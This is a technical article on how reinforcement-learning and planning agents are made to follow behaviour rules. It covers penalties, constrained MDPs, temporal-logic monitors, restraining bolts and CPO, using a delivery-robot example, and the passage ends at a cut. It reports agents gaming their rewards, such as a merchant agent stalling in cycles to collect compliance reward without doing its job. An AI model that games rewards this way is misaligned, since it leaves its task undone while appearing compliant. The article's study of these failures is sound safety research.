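# Behaviour rules for learned policies: how reinforcement-learning and planning agents are made to follow them, and how well the rules hold

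## Learned policies and the rules they are given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. An agent trained this way can become very good at its task and still do things its designers would forbid, such as cutting through a restricted area or deleting the only copy of a file. Behaviour rules are meant to prevent this. Designers state them separately from the task and then need a way to make the agent follow them.

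### A delivery robot as a decision process

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a mail room to an office. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next: its location, whether it is holding a parcel, and its battery charge. In each state it has a few possible *actions*, such as moving one square, picking up, putting down or waiting. Because the floor is slippery, the same action can lead to different states, and the chance of each is called a *transition probability*. After every step the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer set in advance, which here is +50 for handing over the parcel and −1 for each move. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model from operations research in the 1950s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on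 how the robot got there.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Because luck varies from run to run, what counts is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the robot example γ is 1, so returns are plain sums of rewards.

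A planning algorithm has a model of the environment, including the map and the chance of a skid, so it can compute a policy before the robot moves. Value iteration, for example, starts with a guess at the best return obtainable from each state. It replaces each guess with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state that any action offers, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The policy then takes the action with the highest sum in each state. A reinforcement-learning algorithm does not have the transition probabilities, so it learns from what happens as the robot drives about. It alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and shifting the policy towards actions that turned out better. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its parameters. There are often many thousands of them, so nobody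 can tell from reading them what the robot will do in a given corridor.

### Why a penalty is not a rule

The robot must not enter the laboratory that lies between the mail room and the office. The route through the laboratory takes 8 moves. The route around it takes 20 and passes the open door, where the robot has a 2% chance of skidding inside. Staying in the mail room gives a return of zero. The obvious way to enforce the rule is to subtract a penalty w from the return of any trip that enters the laboratory.

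| Setting | Through the laboratory | Way round | Stay put | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 5 | 37 | 29.9 | 0 | Through |
| w = 15 | 27 | 29.7 | 0 | Round |
| w = 2,000 | −1,958 | −10 | 0 | Stay put |
| w = 15, urgent parcel (−2 per move) | 19 | 9.7 | 0 | Through |

A penalty of 15 keeps the robot out of the laboratory until the manager decides to deduct 2 points per move for urgent parcels. Driving through the laboratory then saves more points than the penalty takes away, so the robot does it again. With a penalty of 2,000, the small risk of a skid outweighs the whole value of the delivery.

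A weight of 100 would have worked in both settings, and it is easy to find because there are only three courses of action to add up. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much harder the search becomes as rules are added. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and avoiding an empty battery 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker rule alone, every agent complied and many also navigated well. With the lava rule added, 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that kept both rules and navigated well. With all three rules, none of 343 did. The usable range can also be narrow for a single weight. On a simulated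 locomotion task called Ant-Circle, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports massive violations at a penalty weight of 1, and policies that never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

Published reward functions for self-driving cars show what happens when designers settle on weights by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine of them and calculated the return of two trips: one in which the car drives well and crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. For a finer test they solved

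G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

for p, where G is the return of a trip. This gives the success rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, and hence the crash rate that the reward function tolerates. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of them was written for a racing video game, where road standards hardly apply.) There is a reason for setting collision penalties low: early in training, when the car still crashes constantly, a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the weight can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves.

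Better tuning does not always help, because sometimes no weight gives the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the manager would accept the robot in the laboratory on one trip in ten. Below a weight of about 12.2, the best policy goes through on every trip, and above it, the best policy never goes through on purpose. At exactly the break-even weight, both score the same, and the reward gives no reason to prefer one trip in ten to ten in ten. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If a weighted penalty replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c · sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives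 the worst possible value of cos x. No choice of c leads to arcsin ε. When the objective and the constraints are convex, the right weight does recover the constrained answer, but neural-network training is rarely convex and the right weight is rarely known beforehand.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make designers more accountable than penalty weights do. Someone can check whether an agent stays within a limit of 1%, but a weight of 15 doesn't commit the designer to any level of compliance, and lowering it looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for mere preferences, such as the robot's −1 per move, since nobody minds if it takes a few extra steps for a good reason.

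### From Asimov's laws to hard and soft rules

The idea that some restrictions should take priority over the task is older than the field. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) set out three laws for fictional robots: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made obedience to the First Law a research problem. Their example was a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%, which succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. They called for a credible and computationally tractable way to make agents obey the law, and offered a first attempt for planners.

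The planner takes two commands, *dont-disturb(C)* and *restore(C)*. Under *dont-disturb(C)*, every instance of condition C that is true at the start must stay true after each action. The agent must not add violations, but it need not repair those it finds. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each effect of the action against each such constraint. If deleting a paper would break the constraint "every file has a copy on tape", the planner can first add a step that archives the paper, or it can reject the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order. *Restore(C)* is weaker. Under it, the agent must put things back by the end, for example by recompressing files it had to open, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

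The pair is an early example of a distinction common in the later literature, between *hard rules*, which must never be broken, whatever the gain, and *soft rules*, which allow a limited amount or frequency of violation. Hard rules can severely restrict what an agent can do. In the building above, passing the open door carries a 2% chance of skidding into the laboratory, so the only policy that obeys "never enter the laboratory" is to stay in the mail room. To let the agent leave, the designer has to close the door or soften the rule.

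Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct knowledge, that nothing else changes its world, and that every action has a predictable result. A learning robot on a slippery floor meets none of these assumptions. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, extended the idea to agents that keep learning. She replaced the First Law with properties specific enough to test, such as "Never delete a user's file", and rechecked the agent's plan against them after each change.

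### Kinds of rule

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint numerically, and also mentions rules in formal and natural language. Five kinds are enough for most purposes.

| Kind of rule | Example for the robot | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a state or action | Never enter the laboratory | No step of any run is a forbidden one |
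| Ordering or response rule | Call at the security desk before entering the east wing | Events occur in the required order |
| Budget on expected cost | On average, at most one step per trip in the laboratory | E[total cost] ≤ d |
| Bound on violation probability | Enter the laboratory on at most 1% of trips | P(at least one violation) ≤ δ |
| Instruction in words | "Don't disturb people in meetings" | Depends on how the agent interprets the sentence |

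When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the designer of a ban must decide what counts as breaking it. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) take the strict view and label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. For a rule about order, such as one requiring a robot to call at the security desk before entering the east wing, the designer has to add a memory of past events to the state, because the robot's position does not show whether it called at the desk. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules.

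The budget and the probability bound are easy to confuse. Let each step in the laboratory cost 1. One robot clips a corner of the laboratory on every trip, for a single step. Another keeps out on 99 trips and on the hundredth gets stuck inside for 100 steps. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip and both meet a budget of 1, yet the first breaks the ban on every trip and the second on 1% of them. One inequality connects the two measures:

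P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violating steps]

A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. It is conservative because it would rule out the robot that gets stuck, which already meets the 1% bound. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitably chosen cost limit can imply the probability bound, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. The budget is among the most popular formulations in research, according to Wachi and colleagues, largely because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return and the same algorithms can estimate both. A designer who wants a guarantee for every run needs a stricter condition, such as requiring the total cost to stay below the limit with probability 1.

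A designer who gives a rule in words does not have to define a cost or a forbidden set, but compliance then depends on how the agent interprets the words. For example, a rule about people who are "in a meeting" may not specify whether that includes two people talking in a corridor.

### When a rule has to hold

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are separate questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

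A robot that learns by trial and error may have to enter the laboratory, perhaps many times, before it learns to stay out. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods which learn by interaction do not usually guarantee compliance during learning, and that those which try tend to need strong assumptions, such as known transition probabilities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes throughout learning has an expected cost within the limit. Individual runs may still exceed the limit because the guarantee covers only the expected cost.

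A robot trained only on recorded data breaks no rules during training, because it never moves. But the records may not match the real building, and the finished policy can be unsafe or so cautious that it is useless. Testers can only estimate the policy's expected cost by averaging over a finite number of runs, which is a weak check on rare violations.

A policy that follows a rule in training may break it more often when conditions change or after further training. If the cleaners wax the floor and the chance of a skid rises from 2% to 10%, an unchanged policy breaks the rule five times as often. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms in simulated diabetes care and found that policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on new patients. Anisimov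 and colleagues point out that methods that secure a rule on one task do not address what happens when someone later adapts the policy to another. A common precaution is to penalise changes to the network's important parameters, but a strong enough reward for the new task can override that penalty, just as the urgent parcel overrode the penalty for entering the laboratory.

A designer can apply a rule in the training objective, as a limit on cost (the constrained MDP); to the agent's actions, through a shield that blocks forbidden moves; to policy updates, by accepting only changes that pass a check; or in the instructions the agent receives. The choice affects how much of the rule's effect remains when circumstances change. For example, a shield can keep blocking forbidden moves after the policy beneath it has stopped avoiding them, and this may become apparent only when someone switches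 the shield off.

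## Stating a rule so that a machine can check it

A designer can apply a rule in training, in a shield or in a test of updates only if a program can decide whether a given run broke the rule. A list of forbidden squares is enough to check "never enter the laboratory". For rules about the order of events, designers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs.

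### Always, eventually and until

An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as *lab* for "the robot is in the laboratory". It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators about time.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a (next) | a is true at the next step | X *office*: the robot is in the office one step from now |
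| G a (always) | a is true now and at every later step | G ¬*lab*: never enter the laboratory |
| F a (eventually) | a is true now or at some later step | F *office*: reach the office sooner or later |
| a U b (until) | b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before it | ¬*east* U *desk*: stay out of the east wing until you have called at the security desk |

Designers can nest the operators. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses the task of swinging up a pendulum and holding it there as F G *up*, meaning that from some step onward, the pendulum is always up. In the other order, G F *charge* means that a robot keeps returning to its charger for as long as it runs. Some logics add probabilities. The logic used in *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) allows one probability requirement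 to contain another.

Unlike the English word "until", the until operator U requires its second condition to become true eventually. Under ¬*east* U *desk*, the robot must visit the desk eventually, so a robot that never visits either the east wing or the desk breaks the rule. The operator W ("weak until") removes this requirement. The formula a W b is true if a U b is true, or if a stays true forever.

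### A monitor for the wet-floor rule

Suppose a cleaner mops part of the corridor, and the manager tells the robot: "after crossing the wet floor, do not enter the carpeted room until dry". The robot has no moisture sensor, so the manager counts it as dry once it has rolled over a drying mat. In LTL the rule is:

G ( *wet* → ( ¬*carpet* W *mat* ) )

Standard algorithms turn such a formula into a monitor automaton, a small state machine that tracks a run's status under the rule. The monitor for this formula needs three states, Clear, Dripping and Broken, and starts in Clear. It moves to Dripping when the robot drives onto the wet floor. From Dripping, it returns to Clear if the robot reaches the mat, or moves permanently to Broken if the robot enters the carpeted room. Otherwise its state doesn't change.

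| Step | First run | Monitor | Second run | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail room | Clear | Mail room | Clear |
| 2 | Wet floor | Dripping | Wet floor | Dripping |
| 3 | Hallway | Dripping | Drying mat | Clear |
| 4 | Carpeted room | Broken | Hallway | Clear |
| 5 | | | Carpeted room | Clear |

In both runs the robot goes from the hallway into the carpeted room, but it breaks the rule only in the first. A policy whose only input is the robot's position gets the same input on both hallway visits, so it must enter the carpeted room with the same probability each time. It therefore either breaks the rule or gives up a route that the rule allows.

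The remedy is to add the monitor's state to the agent's state. The result is a *product MDP*, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an original state s and a monitor state q. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, define its transition probabilities as

P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L(s′) is the set of statements true in s′, and Δ is the monitor's transition table. The robot moves as before, and the monitor updates its state after each move. With 100 squares and three monitor states, the product has 300 states. The rule about order becomes a ban on product states that contain Broken, because the probability of obeying the rule equals 1 minus the probability of ever reaching one of them. Any method that keeps an agent out of forbidden states can then enforce the rule.

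Rewards for tasks with several stages need memory for the same reason. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of travelling to a target and then returning to the start. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express this task, because the right reward for a square along the way depends on whether the agent is heading out or returning.

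### What a finite run can prove

After step 4 of the first run, nothing the robot does can undo the violation. Goodall and Belardinelli use the standard term *bad prefix* for a beginning that makes a violation permanent. A rule is a *safety* rule if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. An "eventually" rule has no bad prefixes, because a robot that has not reached the office after a million steps may still get there on the next one.

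| Rule | Can a finite run prove a violation? | Can a finite run prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*lab* (never enter the laboratory) | Yes | No |
| F *office* (reach the office eventually) | No | Yes |
| G F *charge* (keep returning to the charger) | No | No |
| Stay out of the laboratory for the next 200 steps | Yes | Yes |

The last rule is *finitary*, which means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. Adding a deadline makes an "eventually" rule finitary too. A monitor can never rule out that the robot will eventually reach the office, but after 200 steps it can report that the robot did not get there within 200 steps.

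### What an agent cannot learn from samples

The distinction also determines which rules an agent can learn to follow with a guarantee. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that for LTL they exist for finitary formulas and no others.

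The proof uses a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. For example, a robot is in a lift with two buttons. One button takes it to the office and the other to a cellar with no way out, but the robot does not know which is which. Each press works only with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot's goal is to reach the office eventually. It succeeds with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the office button until it works, and with probability 0 if it keeps pressing the other.

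Until the lift moves for the first time, the robot has no evidence about the buttons. The chance that it stays still for all N practice presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case, whatever the algorithm does, it picks the wrong button at least half the time in one of the two possible buildings. To fail with probability at most δ it therefore needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 5%, this is 230 presses if p is 1%, 2,302 if p is 0.1%, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, there is no way to tell when the robot has practised enough. The lift causes the same problem for the rule "never enter the cellar", and Yang and colleagues show how to build a similar pair of environments for any formula that is not finitary. They also ran several published LTL learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of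 samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion for safety rules in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argue that a tiny change in the transition probabilities can reverse which policy is best. Suppose a robot must stay out of the laboratory forever and can park in either of two bays. One bay is level, but in the other the robot has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of rolling into the laboratory. Over an unlimited future it is certain to roll in, so the level bay scores 1 and the other scores 0, yet in a test of a few thousand steps both bays will almost certainly look the same. Discounted reward does not have this problem because events in the distant future hardly count.

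For the same reason, a designer cannot simply replace an "eventually" rule with a discounted reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a choice between a gamble, which has a 50% chance of reaching the goal at once and otherwise never reaches it, and a slow route, which is certain to get there eventually but has only a small chance of arriving at each step. Suppose that small chance is 1% and the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gamble is worth 4.5 points and the slow route about 0.74, so the learner chooses the gamble. The slow route wins only if the discount factor is above about 0.9901. If its chance of arriving were 0.1% per step, the factor would have to exceed 0.999. The right discount factor therefore depends on probabilities that the agent does not know.

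*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes several popular LTL methods as proxies for this reason. Each method has tunable parameters and matches the original formula only in a limit that the parameters approach but never reach. Some translations also contained mistakes. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the first scheme, published in 2014, for turning LTL into rewards for this kind of learning.

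Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. If the designer can promise that every possible transition has a probability of at least, for example, 0.1%, the agent can work out how long to practise. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy converges to satisfying the formula. A planner that already has the correct transition probabilities does not face this problem.

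In practice, the simplest way to avoid the impossibility results is to give the rule a time limit. Most robot trips end, so "never enter the laboratory" can become "do not enter it in the next 200 steps". A one-in-a-million chance of entering at each step adds up to only 0.02% over 200 steps, so a learner that fails to detect it loses almost nothing. The impossibility proofs therefore matter most for systems that run indefinitely.

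### Reward machines and restraining bolts

Once a rule has a monitor, the designer can attach rewards to the monitor's transitions, which makes it a *reward machine*. For the wet-floor rule, the machine could deduct 15 points whenever it moves from Dripping to Broken. Researchers have mostly used reward machines to specify tasks, but as Goodall and Belardinelli note, simple ones can also encode safety rules. Reward machines can also speed up learning, because after one real step the learner can calculate the reward the machine would have given from each of its other states and learn from those imagined cases.

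*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to rules that someone other than the agent's designer imposes. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It must serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot can locate the items and the people, but it cannot identify anyone or keep track of who has had what. The restraining bolt, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, has its own sensors for identity, age and items received. It runs a monitor for the rule, which is written in a version of LTL for finite runs, and sends the robot only the monitor's current state and some extra reward.

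De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of monitor state and robot state, so standard algorithms apply. The proof drops the bolt's own observations from the transition probabilities. This is correct only if those observations would not help to predict the next step once the two states are known, a condition the proof does not state. The method is also limited by the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

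In a simulated party with two guests and four deliveries to make, the robot took about a minute of training to find a policy that followed the rule. In the video game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball to destroy bricks, two agents learned to clear the columns from left to right using the same bolt. The agent that could also shoot at the bricks trained for five minutes, and the one that could only move trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training always found a compliant policy. They state that the method does not guarantee compliance during training or afterwards. The task's own rewards can still outweigh the extra reward for following the rule.

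### Exceptions and duties after a breach

Rules for people often include exceptions and instructions for what to do after a violation. The manager might add that the robot may cross the carpet with wet wheels during a fire alarm, but must report to the cleaners if it does so at any other time. The duty to report is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises only when the agent has broken another rule.

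LTL handles such duties badly. The obvious formula joins "never cross the carpet wet" and "if you cross it wet, report" with "and". Once the robot has crossed wet, the first half is false, so the whole formula is false whether or not the robot reports. A learner that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula therefore gains nothing by reporting.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, use a different language, defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that it deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a general rule can give way to an exception or to a higher-ranked rule. Their *normative supervisor* is a theorem prover for this logic that sits between a trained agent's sensors and its policy. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids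 ghosts. A special pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each, but a "vegan" rule forbids eating them.

At each move, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts. Further rules link moves to the forbidden act; for example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The theorem prover works out which moves are forbidden, and the policy picks the move it rates highest from the rest. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it is consistent with minus the number it overrides, and the policy chooses among the moves with the highest score. Changing the rules does not require retraining the policy.

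The tests covered 1,000 games for each combination of agent and rule. One agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts, and the other had learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ones.

| Agent | Vegan rule | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts ghosts | No | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Hunts ghosts | Yes | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
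| Avoids ghosts | No | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.060 |
| Avoids ghosts | Yes | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |

The supervisor cut the hunter's kills by about 98% with almost no effect on how often it won. The hunter's score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which were bonuses for the ghosts it no longer ate. The remaining violations occur because the supervisor checks one move at a time, so Pac-Man can still end up trapped between two ghosts or in a corner.

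*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also uses the supervisor during training, to punish violations. Its learning method could not handle the full maze, so the tests used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, and the approach leaves out rules about time.

### Compliance by stalling

To cover rules about time, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, returned to restraining bolts and found a loophole. Their agent is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over the goods or try to escape, which in this simulation always fails. The bolt rewarded the merchant at every step for satisfying conditional rules such as

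G ( *at tree* → ¬*extract* ),

which forbids taking wood from trees. In the experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles. They were obeying the rule to the letter. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so an agent that stays away from trees complies at every step, even if it never gets to the market.

A small example shows why a better reward would not have helped. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each one delivered to the market, and the bolt gives r points per compliant step. The discount factor is 0.9. The merchant will leave the wood alone only if r exceeds 103.1. But the merchant can also stall by staying among the bandits and making 15 futile attempts to escape, collecting r each time, before a penalty of 50 points ends the run. Finishing the job is worth more than stalling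 only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions. At r = 104, stalling is worth about 816 points and finishing the job about 753.

Neufeld and colleagues closed the loophole by describing the violation instead, as F (*at tree* ∧ *extract*), and deducting points when it occurs. An agent then earns nothing by standing still. They reset the monitor after each violation because it would otherwise stay in its final state and miss later ones. Each rule has its own monitor and penalty, so a duty to report after a breach still counts when the agent has already broken the first rule. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that a deep-learning method published in 2024 still rewards compliance and is open to the same stalling.

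Penalties bring back the problem of choosing weights. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) calculates them from a ranking of the rules, so that the agent gives priority to the higher-ranked ones. That algorithm works only for small environments. For a larger Pac-Man game, Neufeld and colleagues searched for suitable penalties by trial and error. They also warn against a strict ranking, because if every action carries some risk of breaking the top rule, the agent may neglect the other rules and its task to reduce that risk slightly. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower rule outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

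## Training a policy to keep violations under a limit

A designer can set an acceptable level of violations and let the training algorithm find the penalty weights. The algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agent's measured violations match that level.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a second number per step, the cost C(s, a), and a limit d. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. A policy's expected total cost is

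J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The agent must find a policy π that maximises J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. If there are several rules, each has its own cost and limit. When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the exact solution.

In the delivery robot example, suppose a trip that enters the laboratory has a cost of 1. The route through the laboratory has a return of 42. The way round has a return of 30 and an expected cost of 0.02, because of the open door. If the manager limits the expected cost to 0.1, the best policy is a mixture: the robot goes through the laboratory on about 8.2% of trips, chosen at random, and goes round on the rest. This gives an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected return of about 31. No fixed penalty weight makes this mixture the only optimal policy.

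### Adjusting the penalty during training

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a penalty weight that changes during training. The method starts from the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a policy over the limit, the bracket is positive, so a large enough λ makes L as low as you like. For a policy within the limit, the lowest value of L is J(π), at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum of L over λ therefore solves the constrained problem. In practice, algorithms work in the other order, first looking for the best policy at the current λ and then adjusting λ to lower L. Both orders give the same optimal value if at least one policy stays strictly below the limit and the learner can choose among all policies, including random mixtures.

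Each half of the procedure is simple. With λ fixed, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC. With the policy fixed, the slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a downhill step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)).

The penalty weight λ rises when the agent is over the limit and falls when it is under. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps λ from going negative, which would reward violations.

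Suppose λ is 12 and η is 0.5. The penalty is still below the break-even weight of about 12.24, so the robot drives through the laboratory and its cost is 1. The update gives λ = 12 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 12.45. The route around the laboratory now scores higher, so the cost drops to 0.02 and λ falls by 0.04 at each update. After six of these updates, λ is below break-even and the robot drives through the laboratory again. In the long run the robot uses the laboratory policy for 8.2% of the updates, which is the right mixture, but it has only one policy at a time, and when training stops it is left with the most recent one.

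A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the swings remain. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the value of λ that minimises L jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimate is perfect. Updating λ in small steps avoids the jump, but λ can then lag behind the policy. In an experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than the zone it had to stay in. It roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose too sharply for the multiplier to keep up. Starting λ at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return.

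One remedy is to update the multiplier with a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a method also used in thermostats and cruise control. The plain update reacts only to the accumulated excess over the limit, while a PID controller also reacts to the excess's current size and trend. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found that PID control made training steadier but left the final policies much the same. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the multiplier and give the agent a small bonus for being under the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it.

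Yu and colleagues keep the multiplier but choose it by minimising a curved function whose single lowest point moves smoothly as the policy changes. The penalty applies when the ordinary average cost plus a second average, which gives more weight to the runs with the highest returns, exceeds the limit. With averages of 14 and 16 and a limit of 25, the agent is penalised even though its average cost is well within the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, one version of the method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings and kept its average cost within budget in all six. The convergence proof covers only small problems in which the policy stores separate probabilities for every state.

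### Keeping each update within the limit

With a Lagrangian method, only the policy at the end of training is supposed to meet the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy along the way within it as well. At each update, CPO runs the current policy and estimates three things: its cost J_c, the direction g in which changing the network's parameters raises the return fastest, and the corresponding direction b for cost. It then looks for the parameter change Δ that solves

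maximise g·Δ subject to J_c + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition is a linearised cost limit, which treats cost as if it changed linearly with the policy's parameters. This is reasonable only for small changes, so the second condition, the *trust region*, caps how much an update can alter the policy's action probabilities. The matrix H measures how much a parameter change alters them, and δ is the cap. CPO solves for a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one, so the multiplier doesn't lag.

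For example, if the current cost is 23 and the limit is 25, the step may raise the predicted cost by at most 2. If the current cost is 40 and steps inside the trust region can lower it by at most 6, none of them can reach 25. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and lowers the predicted cost as fast as possible. In both cases, CPO shrinks the step if necessary until estimates from the collected runs satisfy the conditions.

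The method comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action instead of the old one. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 100. With a limit of 25, the bound exceeds that maximum once ε is above about 0.05, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, without the straight-line approximation or sampling error. It applies to expected cost, so individual runs can be much worse.

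In experiments, CPO kept to the limit much better than the bound guarantees. In the simplest tasks, its cost settled almost exactly at the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost went above and below it. As a safety margin, the experimenters added a term to the cost that predicted the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. This learned term made up for nearly all of the remaining error.

### What an average of 25 can contain

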